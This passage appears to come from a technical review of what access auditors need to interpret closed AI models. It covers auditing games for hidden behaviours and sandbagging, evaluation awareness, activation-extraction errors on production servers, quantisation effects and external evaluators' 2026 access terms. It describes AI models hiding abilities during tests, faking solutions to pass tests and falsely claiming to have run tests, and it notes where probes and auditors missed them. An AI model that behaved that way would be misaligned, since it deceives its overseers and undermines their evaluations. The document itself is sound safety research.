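Activation-based tools helped on one type of target, models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had gone through the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. On these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The rate stayed at about 34% for models that had learned from example conversations and had the same milder training. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by nearly 4 points. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditor often failed to use good evidence. For example, SAE features on one model pointed clearly to competitive programming, but the auditor asked generic coding questions and missed that the model was faking solutions to pass tests.

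Three of the best tools in this comparison need an interface that, unlike a chat window, accepts text outside the chat format, lets the user write the start of the model's reply, or lets the model write the user's next message. A provider can offer such an interface without exposing any activations.

Karvonen and colleagues tested activation tools on behaviours that no one had planted. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and predicted whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and SAEs did not improve its predictions on either of two target models, and the result held with predictors from OpenAI and Google. The tools' explanations usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely the link between them. Explanations from natural language autoencoders explicitly identified the cause for only 0.6%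 of the edits that had an effect. The test allowed only read access, because an auditor who could intervene could run the experiment directly. It therefore doesn't measure the value of patching or steering.

*Computation, not weight access*, a November 2026 study of small clinical networks, comes closest to a controlled comparison of access. The networks had up to 38,401 weights and were trained on simulated patients to predict deaths after a brain haemorrhage. GPT-6 Astra had a tool for running calculations, which gave it access to either the weights or only the network's predictions. It recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs, and was as accurate in the 18 runs with predictions alone as in the others. One network was trained on records that left out some deaths among women farmers over 65. Astra identified that group in all three runs with the weights and all three without them.

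These networks take at most 20 numbers as input, so Astra could compute predictions for a whole synthetic population and look for groups that stood out. No one can do that for a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different 20-token prompts. Casper and colleagues begin with this difficulty. Even in the clinical study, a short script could find nearly the same group in under a second only because its designers knew what kind of group to look for. Repairing the networks did require the weights, and Astra did worst at that task.

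*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a team could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during tests. The team had 160 person-hours to study five models, two of which were sandbagging, by analysing transcripts, trying prompts and running probes on the models' internals. It judged only one of the five correctly, clearing one sandbagging model and suspecting all three harmless ones. The probes had correctly flagged the sandbagging model that the team cleared, but the team didn't trust them enough to act on the result.

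In the next phase, the team could also fine-tune the models and had 80 more hours. Training on a single correct solution raised the missed model's scores sharply, and the team changed its verdict, finishing with two of five correct. Later analysis showed that the same method would have raised the other sandbagging model's score by 35 percentage points, but the team had run out of time. The method also raised one harmless model's score by 10 points, so a gain is not proof of sandbagging. The team had the weights throughout, so the game compares techniques, not interfaces. With five models and one team, it can't give reliable rates.

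The technique that did best in that auditing game needs only text and a fine-tuning service. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, so the result supports their conclusion. However, an interface that returns no activations could still provide what the auditors needed.

The newer results conflict with Casper and colleagues mainly over how much today's tools add. Their paper describes what internal access makes possible, while the benchmarks measure what an auditor currently achieves with it. For finding planted behaviours, well-designed prompting has done at least as well as reading activations, though gradients are a modest exception. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats access to a model's outputs as the minimum for any audit, on the grounds that outputs show how the system really behaves, and discusses when an audit needs more.

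Casper and colleagues argue that an audit needs more access when it has to rule something out. They imagine an auditor checking whether a model changes its answers to suit the user's politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence that it doesn't than any number of even-handed replies. But a failed probe rules out only what that probe could have found. Even with the weights, the sandbagging team had trouble clearing harmless models, and the only one it cleared was a model it had been able to train.

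## Checking that a production server returns the right activations

A researcher who studies a model through an interface has to trust that each vector comes from the request, token and layer on its label. Users can sometimes see a server's mistakes in its text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug that Anthropic took weeks to notice, which put Thai or Chinese characters in some replies to English prompts. Mistakes in activations are harder to see, because a vector from the wrong token still has 4,096 numbers of ordinary size, and a probe will still give it a score.

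### How fast servers differ from a plain forward pass

In the simplest research code, the model processes one prompt at a time, on one GPU, in a single pass, so row 5 of a layer's output is the vector for token 5. Serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang drop this arrangement to run faster.

With continuous batching, the server merges whatever requests are waiting into one forward pass. Goodfire explains that the output is a flat list of vectors, with unrelated prompts joined end to end. If Ann's 5-token prompt comes first and Ben's comes next, Ben's first vector is row 6. Code that gets the boundaries wrong can give Ben some of Ann's vectors. This is also a privacy problem, because another model may be able to reconstruct Ann's text from her vectors.

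Long prompts cause a different mix-up because the server splits them into chunks during prefill, the stage in which it processes the prompt, and runs each chunk in a separate pass. With 512-token chunks, token 600 is row 88 of the second chunk. Code that ignores the offset labels that row token 88, and code that saves the last token of each pass saves token 512 as well as the last token of the prompt.

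Tensor parallelism splits each layer's matrices across several GPUs. If the illustrative model runs on 8 GPUs, each one computes 2,048 of a layer's 16,384 neurons. Each GPU multiplies its neurons by its part of the down-projection, and the GPUs then add their eight results to get the MLP block's output. Before that addition, each GPU has a vector of the right length that contains only part of the sum. If all eight GPUs add a steering vector before the addition, the output includes it eight times. If only one GPU adds it afterwards, the GPUs continue with different copies of the residual stream.

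Prefix caching saves time when many requests start with the same text, such as a system prompt. The server skips the tokens whose keys and values it has already stored, so it can't return activations for them or steer them. If the first 900 tokens of a 1,000-token prompt come from the cache, the server applies a steering vector only to the last 100. A worse problem for an experiment is that a control run without steering may reuse keys and values from a steered run, unless the server caches them separately.

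In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model accepts only two of four proposed tokens, the server has still computed vectors for all four. A tool that saves every vector will return some for text that the user never received.

Servers use a feature called CUDA graphs to record a sequence of GPU operations once and replay it. Ordinary Python hooks don't run during the replay, so a steering vector added by a hook can have no effect, with no error message.

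Even without bugs, repeated runs can differ. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In bfloat16, 100 + 0.2 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.2 gives 100 again. But 0.2 + 0.2 is 0.4, and 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100.5. The order can depend on the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which Thinking Machines Lab ran the same prompt 1,000 times through a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model and got 80 different replies, although the model always output its most likely token. In mixture-of-experts models, other users' tokens can also affect which experts process a token, because each expert has limited capacity. Special GPU kernels can remove much of the variation, but only while the hardware and software stay the same.

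### Tools that handle these problems

vLLM-Lens is an open-source plugin for vLLM, developed by Alan Cooney. In an ordinary request, the user lists the layers to read, or supplies steering vectors with their layers, positions and strengths. vLLM records where each request starts and ends in the flat list, and the plugin uses this record to copy or change only that request's rows. Steered and unsteered requests can therefore share a batch. With tensor parallelism, the plugin steers on every GPU that shares the layer, but copies activations from only one, because after the GPUs add up their results they all hold the same vector. vLLM often computes a few tokens more than a reply needs, so the plugin trims the extra vectors. Its project page doesn't mention prefix caching, chunked prefill or speculative decoding, so users should test those cases themselves.

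The developers compared vLLM-Lens with other tools by timing how long each took to save one layer's activations for every token while OPT-30B, an open-weight model, wrote 1,000 replies. On one GPU, vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face's Transformers library, 10.6 times as fast as the version of NNsight that runs on vLLM, and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens, a popular research library. vLLM-Lens was about 20% slower than vLLM without extraction. The developers had tuned their plugin on the same computers, which may have favoured it. A newer version of NNsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU but took 1.9 times as long on four. Separately, vLLM-Lens ran three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, in under four and a half minutes on four multi-GPU machines.

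vLLM-Lens works only on the residual stream. A user who needs other hook points, for example to study single heads, has to edit the plugin's source code.

Ko and colleagues released version 1 of vLLM Hook in November 2026. The plugin recalculates attention weights from queries and keys, captures residual-stream vectors, and can steer the model. By default, it builds its operations into the CUDA graphs, so they also run when the graphs are replayed. Ordinary hooks work only with the graphs turned off.

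vLLM has also had its own extraction feature since version 0.18.0. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that it uses the path for speculative decoding. The server runs a dummy draft model that guesses nothing and stores the large model's residual-stream vectors in its own KV cache. Because these vectors don't depend on later tokens, the server can reuse them along with the cached prefix. This solves the problem of missing vectors. The design was also meant to support chunked prefill, but according to vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, users currently have to turn chunking off.

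| Tool | Reads | Writes | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM-Lens | Residual stream | Steering vectors | Other hook points require changes to the source code |
| vLLM Hook | Residual stream, queries and keys | Steering vectors | Ordinary hooks don't run with CUDA graphs |
| vLLM's own feature | Residual stream | None | Chunked prefill must be off, and generated tokens need an extra setting |

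How much a tool slows the server depends on how it copies the data. ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction* compares vLLM's built-in extraction feature with DMI, which reads far more hook points. With 32 prompts in a batch, vLLM's feature slowed prefill by 41.7% and DMI slowed it by 2.7%. With one prompt, the slowdowns were 20.4% for vLLM's feature and 14.0% for DMI. ProjectDMX was testing its own tool, used one small model and one GPU, and left out the overhead of saving the data to disk.

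### Testing a server

Many of these errors appear only with long prompts or heavy traffic, so the test prompts should include one longer than the server's chunk size and two that share a long beginning. The researcher should send each prompt both alone and among many other requests. Counting the vectors also helps, since a 1,000-token prompt should return 1,000 vectors at each layer. If there are fewer, the server probably skipped cached tokens. If there are more, the extra ones may come from tokens the server guessed and then rejected, or from another request.

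| Test | Access needed | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same request | Reads | Normal variation, and mix-ups that depend on traffic |
| Recalculate the logits | Last-layer reads, and logits or log-probabilities | Vectors from the wrong token or request |
| Write back what was read | Reads and writes | Reads and writes at different places |
| Add up the blocks | Reads inside a layer | Partial vectors and mislabelled layers |
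| Compare with a reference copy | An open-weight model on the same server | Wrong precision, and errors in any layer |
| Compare probe scores | The same, and labelled texts | Whether the remaining errors matter for the study |

Repeating a request shows how much variation is normal, which the other tests need as a baseline. A simple measure is the distance between two readings of the same vector, divided by the length of one of them:

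difference = ‖h₁ − h₂‖ / ‖h₁‖

If the first reading is (3, 4) and the second is (3, 4.1), the distance between them is 0.1 and the length of the first is 5, so the relative difference is 0.02. The researcher repeats this for about 20 runs and several layers. The cache should be off or empty for this test, because if the server returns stored vectors for a cached prompt, the normal variation will look like zero.

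If a prompt produces similar vectors every time it runs alone but a very different one in a busy batch, the server probably returned the activations from someone else's prompt. The unusually large values at the first token can hide this difference, so the researcher should leave that token out and subtract the average activation before comparing.

To recalculate the logits, the researcher applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to the last layer's vector. If the server returns log-probabilities of −0.5 for "truth" and −2.0 for "lie", the recalculated logits should differ by 1.5, apart from rounding. If the labels are off by one token, the recalculated logits will be the prediction for a different position. vLLM returns the last layer's vector before the final normalisation. Other software may return it afterwards, and normalising it again would give the wrong logits.

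Outsiders don't have a closed model's unembedding matrix, but they can run a version of this test if the server gives the logit of any token they name. They divide each last-layer vector by its root mean square, as the final normalisation in most current models does. The logit of "the" should then be a fixed weighted sum of the vector's 4,096 entries. They can estimate the weights from about 5,000 tokens, which takes 41 MB of activations, and then predict the logit on other tokens. The predictions will be poor if the vectors are matched to the wrong tokens. Giving the logits of named tokens, like returning full logits, lets users work out rows of the unembedding matrix, up to a scale factor for each entry.

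For the write-back test, the researcher reads the residual stream after layer 30, writes the same values back to the same place and checks that the logits are unchanged. A server that ignores writes would also pass, so the researcher then adds a vector v and reads the activation again just after the write. It should have changed by v. If it changed by 8v, several GPUs probably each added the vector before combining their results.

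A stricter test uses two prompts with the same number of tokens, such as the ones about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. The researcher copies the residual stream after layer 20, at every position, from the first prompt's run into the second's. All later layers then receive the same input as in the first run, so the logits for the next token should match those from the first run. If the server skipped cached tokens when it wrote the activations, the logits won't match. The comparison is valid only for the next token, because when the model generates another one, layers 1 to 20 use keys and values from the second prompt.

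If an interface returns the attention and MLP outputs, a researcher can check that adding them to the vector entering a layer gives the vector leaving it. The match won't be exact. For an entry between 64 and 128, each bfloat16 addition can be off by up to 0.25, so a total error of up to 0.5 is normal. If the server returns only part of the MLP output, the error will usually be much larger.

These checks compare the server with itself. Comparing its activations with those from a trusted copy of the model can also show whether the server runs the right model at the right precision. The researcher runs an open-weight model on the server and in a reference program, checks that the token IDs match, and compares the activations layer by layer. For a closed model, only someone with the weights can run the reference copy. A provider can test its software with an open-weight model, but passing that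 test doesn't show that it configured the closed model correctly.

Karvonen and colleagues developed a way to reduce the amount of data this comparison requires. The server and a trusted party multiply each activation by the same random matrix, which reduces it to a few numbers, such as 8 or 32, while roughly preserving distances. They then measure the distance between the two short vectors. An outside evaluator with the weights could publish these numbers for a set of test prompts, and other users could check the server against them without receiving the model.

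The same study shows that the choice of reference matters. The team collected vectors from several setups it considered acceptable, with different GPUs and different ways of splitting the model, then looked for servers that differed from the reference more than those setups did. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, Hugging Face's software differed from vLLM by about as much as a server with its KV cache compressed to 8 bits did. The team left the Hugging Face runs out of its main results. Whether a gap of that size is acceptable depends on the experiment.

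To check the server, a researcher can train a probe on activations from the reference copy, then test it on activations from both the copy and the server for the same held-out texts. With 500 texts and 95% accuracy, chance alone gives a standard error of about one percentage point, so counting the texts on which the probe's predictions differ between the two sources is better than comparing accuracies. A probe on the last token is a better test than one that averages over the whole text, because an average hardly changes if every token position is off by one.

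### How quantisation changes probes, steering vectors and features

Compressing a model's weights to 8 or 4 bits, called quantisation, changes every activation slightly. Karvonen and colleagues could tell a model with 4-bit weights from its 16-bit version almost perfectly by comparing activations for two tokens. They needed about 300 tokens when they had only the text.

A detectable change in activations does not always affect the result. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) built difference-of-means steering vectors for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each run in 16-bit, 8-bit and NF4, a common 4-bit format. They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Similarity to the 16-bit vectors was 0.989 to 0.998 for the 8-bit vectors and 0.945 to 0.990 for the NF4 vectors. A similarity of 0.945 is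 an angle of about 19 degrees.

Quantisation can affect the rest of the model more than it affects the steering vector. Without any steering, 4-bit NF4 quantisation reduced Mistral 7B's accuracy on a school maths test from 54.5% to 36.5%. A researcher who compared a steered 4-bit model with an unsteered 16-bit one would blame the steering for this drop.

Bhandari and Wade built a new vector at each precision, so their study doesn't show whether a vector from one precision works at another. In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov (2026) tested this on two models with about 2 billion parameters, using a steering method that adds a different vector depending on the activation. NF4 changed the average added vector by 11% to 13% of its length. Steering methods built at 16-bit precision still reduced toxic replies in the NF4 model, with no significant loss compared with rebuilding them in NF4. However,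 a loss equal to as much as 14% of the toxicity that remains after difference-of-means steering is still possible.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers*, the study of 768 probes, similarly found that they worked across numerical precisions. *DECK* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.98 between the last-layer activations of Llama 3 8B in NF4 and in 16 bits, and probes trained on each gave the same results. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) trains probes on quantised models' own activations. At detecting hallucinations, these probes beat methods that compare several sampled replies by at least 0.367 AUROC on every model and dataset. Neither of the last two results shows that a probe trained on a 16-bit model's activations works on the 4-bit version without retraining.

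Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are more fragile. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, applied an SAE trained on the 16-bit Gemma 2 2B to the same model with rounded weights. A feature "survived" if its values on 500,000 tokens had a correlation above 0.9 with its values in the original model. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Bits per weight | Features that survived | Change in perplexity |
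|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 12.4% | +46.1% |

At 6 bits, perplexity had hardly changed, but half the features failed the test. Most of these were blurred, with a correlation between 0.5 and 0.9. Features with a low peak activation were affected most, which fits how an SAE works, since a feature with a threshold of 10 is set to zero if its value drops from 10.1 to 9.9. Comparing the 16-bit version of the smaller model, Pythia 70M, with itself gave a correlation of 1, so the method didn't create the differences.

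Duan used a simple rounding scheme, with one scale for each row of a weight matrix, and the better methods in real servers may do less damage at 4 bits. The perplexity figures also look oddly high. The unrounded model scored 459 in the main test and 46 in a more careful one, while *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) reports 8.84 for the similarly small Llama 3.2 3B on text from the same source, even with compressed activations. Small changes from such a poor baseline don't mean much. The survival figures don't depend on the perplexity test, but if the high perplexity came from a problem with the model's input, that problem could affect the activations too.

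*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers* also covers servers that compress activations as well as weights. Restoring 8-bit activations in 30 attention heads that matter for retrieving information raised accuracy on a retrieval test by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for 30 random heads. Perplexity fell from 8.84 to 8.81 in both cases. A researcher who studies specific heads therefore can't rely on the server's general quality scores, such as perplexity.

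### Which methods tolerate the errors

Linear probes and steering vectors still work despite normal variation between runs, and usually with 8-bit weights. At 4 bits, rebuilding them from the server's own activations is safer. SAEs also seem to work at 8 bits, but with fewer bits a researcher should compare their features on a sample of text before using them. Transcoders probably behave similarly, although these studies didn't test them. Some of the damage from quantization would appear as larger error nodes in an attribution graph.

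Methods that keep only the top-scoring token can be unstable even at 16 bits. *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026) tests a way to identify a model by the token it moves to after a repeated one. Running the weights in bfloat16 instead of 32-bit precision changed this token in 2% of cases for one model and 80% for another. Most changes happened where two tokens were nearly tied. The top token of a logit lens has the same weakness, so it is better to record the scores of several tokens than only the top one.

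The same study also shows how an average can mislead. A 4-bit version of Pythia 410M matched the original on all but 8 of 3,471 tokens. But those 8 were the only tokens with the property the test was meant to detect, so the 4-bit model had lost that property completely.

Whether normal variation between runs matters for patching depends on the size of the effect. Suppose repeated runs typically change the logit difference by 0.05. In the Eiffel Tower example, the clean and corrupted runs differ by 7, so this is less than 1% of the range. But in a single run, the noise would hide a head with a true effect of 0.02. Averaging over 500 prompts reduces the noise to about 0.002, as long as the errors are independent. Finite differences are more sensitive to this noise because they divide by the step size. With a step of 0.1, a variation of 0.05 becomes an error of 0.5 in the slope.

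Quantisation can also change the behaviour under study. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) examines models that had picked up a hidden preference during training. Compressing the weights to 8 bits did not change the preference, but compressing them to 4 bits did, even though the models still wrote fluently. An auditor who studies the 16-bit version may therefore reach the wrong conclusion about the 4-bit version that customers use, even if every activation is correct.

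No method works well when the server returns activations from the wrong request or token. Averaging over many texts reduces random noise, but it doesn't remove an error that affects every long prompt in the same way. An experiment that compares long prompts with short ones could therefore show a difference caused only by the server.

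## Matching a research question to the least access that answers it

A researcher who trusts the activations a server returns must still decide how much access to request. The table below covers thirteen families of methods on a closed model. Each column adds one kind of access to those in the columns to its left. Residual reads include the midpoint between the attention and MLP blocks. "Component hook points" means reads, writes and gradients at attention heads, their queries, keys and values, neurons, and the input and output of each MLP block. Costs are for the illustrative model. "Fails" means that the method itself fails, though a substitute may still answer the question.

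| Method family | Text only | + Log-probabilities | + Residual reads | + Residual writes | + Residual gradients | + Component hook points | + Bulk export | Weights and checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt edits | Cost: 30 replies per version | Works | Works | Works | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Linear probes | Fails | Fails | Works | Works | Works | Works | Works | Works |
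| Logit lens | Fails | Fails | Cost: 5,000 tokens to fit unembedding rows | Same cost | Same cost | Same cost | Same cost | Works |
| Models that describe activations | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Cost: training another model to accept the vectors | Works |
| Steering | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Patching by layer and position | Fails | Fails | Fails | Cost: 1,200 runs | Works | Works | Works | Works |
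| Trained directions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Cost: 4.1 million runs | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Head attribution and path patching | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works | Works | Works |
| Attention patterns | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Cost: recomputing them from queries and keys | Same cost | Works |
| Training sparse dictionaries | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Cost: 24.6 TB per layer | Works |
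| Attribution graphs | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Cost: neurons in place of features | Cost: 2.9 PB for a dictionary | Works |
| Weight analysis | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Cost: solving for each matrix | Same cost | Works |
| Studies of training | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works |

Six of the thirteen families need no deeper access than the residual stream. Component hook points add four more, although researchers can use three of those only with drawbacks. A provider can therefore support a lot of research by offering residual reads, writes and gradients, without exposing the inside of any block.

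A provider can also make a method available with less access than the table lists by running it for the user. It can return a logit lens's top words, the edges of an attribution graph, or the active features of a dictionary it has already trained. The user then depends on the provider's choices, such as which prompts its dictionary covers.

The earlier columns rule out studies of training only because they assume access to one finished model. A provider could offer the same kinds of access to training checkpoints.

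### Does the model represent that it is being tested?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) cites evidence that the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 wrote about being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20% during part of its training. Researchers who only want to know whether a model mentions tests need just its text and unedited reasoning. But a model might recognise a test without writing about it. Looking for that requires read access to its residual stream, and checking whether it affects behaviour requires write access.

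The main difficulty is that test prompts usually look different from ordinary ones. They may be tidier, or use invented company names. A probe trained on benchmark questions and customer messages could score well just by recognising the style. A better dataset has 500 tasks, each in two versions that differ only in a detail that gives the test away, such as a note about grading. Another 250 tasks from a different source, also in two versions, make up the final test. That makes 1,500 prompts. The researcher requests the residual stream after every layer at the last token of each prompt:

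1,500 × 60 × 8,192 bytes = 737 MB

If the provider doesn't want to release individual vectors, it can return the average vector at each layer for each version of the 500 tasks, about 1 MB in total. The researcher subtracts one version's average from the other's to get a probe direction for each layer, uploads the 60 directions, and receives scores for the remaining 500 prompts.

A good score on the new source shows that the model's activations contain information about the test. To find out whether the model uses it, the researcher adds the direction to the residual stream while the model works on 200 tasks, at four strengths and at zero. The outcome should be something other than talk about tests, since the vector may prompt that by itself. In coding tasks, for example, the outcome could be how often the model takes a forbidden shortcut. Random vectors of the same lengths serve as a control.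 The experiment takes 1,800 replies:

200 × 5 + 200 × 4 = 1,800

With 200 replies per condition, the difference between two rates has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, so the experiment would miss small effects.

If the probe works but steering changes nothing, the researcher can say that the information is present but has no evidence that the model acts on it. If steering also changes the rate of shortcuts, and the random vectors don't, that supports the claim that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Before drawing either conclusion, the researcher should check that the server also applies steering to cached tokens.

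### Which components cause one answer?

Suppose a model answers a question incorrectly, and a researcher wants to know which attention heads and MLP blocks are responsible. Access to the residual stream can only narrow the cause down to a layer and a position. To identify the components, the researcher needs hook points at each head's result, before the output projection, and at each MLP block's output. The researcher also needs a comparison prompt of the same length that the model answers correctly, and the logits of both answers.

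The illustrative model has 3,900 heads and MLP blocks in total, and attribution patching can estimate the effects of all of them at once. If the server returns one estimate per component and position, the download is 3,900 × 20 = 78,000 numbers, or about 312 kB. If the server returns the raw vectors instead, the researcher needs activations from both runs and gradients from one. Head results and MLP outputs take up 16,384 bytes per layer and token, so the total is

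3 × 16,384 × 60 × 20 bytes = 59 MB

Either amount is small, so a provider has no practical reason to refuse the raw vectors, though it may have a security reason.

The estimates can be wrong, so the researcher patches the 50 highest-ranked components one at a time, in both directions, which takes 100 runs. They then split the other 3,850 components into 20 random groups and patch each group as a whole. Doing this for three different splits takes 60 more runs and reduces the chance of missing a large effect. Without gradients, the researcher would patch all 3,900 components individually, which is still feasible for one prompt. For a question about a single answer, write access at component hook points therefore matters more than gradients.

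The researcher can use one more run to patch all 50 components together. If that changes the answer but no single patch does, several components probably supply the same information. If it doesn't change the answer, the list is incomplete or other parts of the model are compensating. The researcher should also repeat the procedure with a few different comparison prompts.

### What changed between two training checkpoints?

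What training changed between two checkpoints is too broad a question for a single experiment, so it makes sense to start with the least access and use more only where the two models differ. The researcher can have both checkpoints score the same million tokens of text, which produces 8 MB of log-probabilities in total at 4 bytes each. The tokens whose log-probabilities differ most show what kind of text the training affected. Sampling replies to a fixed set of prompts can then reveal changes in behaviour that log-probabilities on existing text would miss.

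Suppose the later checkpoint has started to claim that it ran tests when it didn't, and the two checkpoints reliably give different next tokens on a set of 500 prompts of 100 tokens each. To find which layers matter, the researcher runs each prompt through the later checkpoint and saves the residual stream after one layer at every position. They then write these vectors into the earlier checkpoint at the same layer and positions, and run its remaining layers. If patching after layer 20 makes the earlier checkpoint give the later one's next token, changes in the first 20 layers are enough to produce the new behaviour.

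Testing every layer takes 500 × 60 = 30,000 patched runs. The saved vectors would take up 24.6 GB, so they should stay on the server, which must be able to pass activations from one checkpoint to the other. The researcher receives only the log-probabilities of two tokens per run, about 240 kB in total.

Patching between two checkpoints assumes that they represent information in nearly the same way. A simple control is to repeat the patching on prompts that both checkpoints answer identically. If it changes those answers, the checkpoints' representations differ too much for the results on other prompts to mean much.

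Testing every saved checkpoint is the safer way to find out when the change happened. A binary search over the checkpoints works only if the behaviour appears once and stays, and Charnock and colleagues recommend looking for tendencies that rise during training and then fall sharply. They also point out that a released model may show no visible trace of behaviour that was detectable midway through training.

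None of this explains why training produced the change. To find out, Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators examine the training data and environments used between checkpoints. They suggest inspecting random samples of the environments, since such data is mainly sensitive in bulk. They also note that checkpoints are fairly easy to provide, because a developer can serve them over an API just like released models.

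### What access levels leave out

The three requests would be hard to describe with the labels that companies and regulators use. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026) has one of the most detailed sets, with three access levels based on black-box, grey-box and white-box access. The paper connects these levels to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word.

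| Access in the thirteen-family table | Category in the January 2026 paper | Access level that includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Text, including from checkpoints | Black-box | 1 |
| Log-probabilities | Grey-box | 2 |
| Seeing activations | Grey-box | 3 |
| Changing activations | White-box | 3 |
| Gradients | White-box | 3 |
| Component hook points | Not separate | Not separate |
| Bulk export | Not separate | Not separate |

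The paper is inconsistent about which access reading activations requires. Its overview of model access puts reading them in the grey-box category, but Access Level 2, which it calls grey-box, adds fine-tuning, sampling controls, log-probabilities and the responses of safety classifiers, not activations. Those become available only at Level 3, together with writes and gradients. The paper regards Level 2 as the current state of the art under the Code and within reach for companies today. On that reading, a company could meet the state of the art without providing any activations, and a researcher who needed only 737 MB of residual vectors would have to argue for the same level of access as someone who wanted every gradient.

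Other papers draw the boundaries differently. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) places steering and attribution patching in the grey-box range, although steering changes activations and attribution patching needs gradients. Its text also puts circuit-level work there, but a figure caption gives that work as an example of a method that needs white-box access. Two people who agree on "grey-box access" may therefore expect quite different kinds of access.

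A request should list each operation separately, with its hook points, layers, token positions and number of tokens. It should name the exact model version and numerical precision, and say whether the cache must be off and which data leaves the server. For gradients, it should also name the quantity to differentiate. The request for the testing experiment might begin: "Read the residual stream after all 60 layers at the last prompt token, for 1,500 prompts, at the precision customers use, with prefix caching off." A provider can estimate the cost and risk of a request this specific, but not of a request for "white-box access".

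### What outside assessors received in late 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic began with METR on October 15. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants trusted outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions. According to CNA, a Singapore news outlet, Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. METR is on the highest tier. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions to METR's findings but can't veto them. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is on the lowest tier and needs approval to publish.

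The same article says that model architecture is off limits to METR. An earlier version, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, mentions "certain model architecture details" only among the things Anthropic can redact from publications. The difference matters for interpretability because an activation's length reveals the model's width, and a list of hook points reveals the number of layers. If METR may not know the architecture at all, it can't work with raw activations, though Anthropic could still give it probe scores or the values of labelled features.

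OpenAI announced its arrangements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research (which tests whether models covertly work against their developers) and Transluce (a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's general list of resources, which includes checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, provided "based on what each evaluation needs". The newsletter thezvi reproduces the terms for each assessor.

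| Assessor | Access in the published terms | Methods the terms clearly permit | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems roughly equivalent to those of the risk teams | Prompt edits | Whether the risk teams' tools include activations |
| METR at OpenAI | Sampling from checkpoints of the largest reinforcement learning run, transcripts and monitoring records | Prompt edits, and comparing checkpoints by their text | Log-probabilities and anything internal |
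| Apollo Research | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, and tools and compute for its own tests | The same | Whether "tools" covers probes or patching |
| Transluce | A handful of models, with their unedited reasoning and some of its own tooling | Prompt edits | Whether its tools may read activations |
| Goodfire | Model internals, through its own interpretability platform | Reading activations | Hook points, writes, gradients and volume |

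Of these arrangements, only Goodfire's terms mention model internals. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news report, adds that Goodfire's access includes internal signals from training runs. That could allow the use of probes and sparse dictionaries on successive checkpoints, but Goodfire's announcement never defines its "deep access", as Mother Jones points out. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to fix problems, so it is closer to contract research than to an independent audit. Goodfire has said it will publish some of what it learns.

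The other assessors' terms support the text stages of the three requests and little else. At OpenAI, METR could sample checkpoints to find out when a behaviour appeared, but the published terms don't include permission to then patch one checkpoint's activations into another to find the layers responsible. Apollo has the best case for requesting activations, since its terms include compute for independent tests and a team of six for four months. However, Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can refuse Apollo information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and a company could cite any of these reasons to withhold activations.

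Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most explicit about the pilot's limits. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and Transluce says its staff won't have access comparable to an employee's. They can request more, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI approved or declined. If other assessors did the same, outsiders could learn which kinds of access companies refuse and why.

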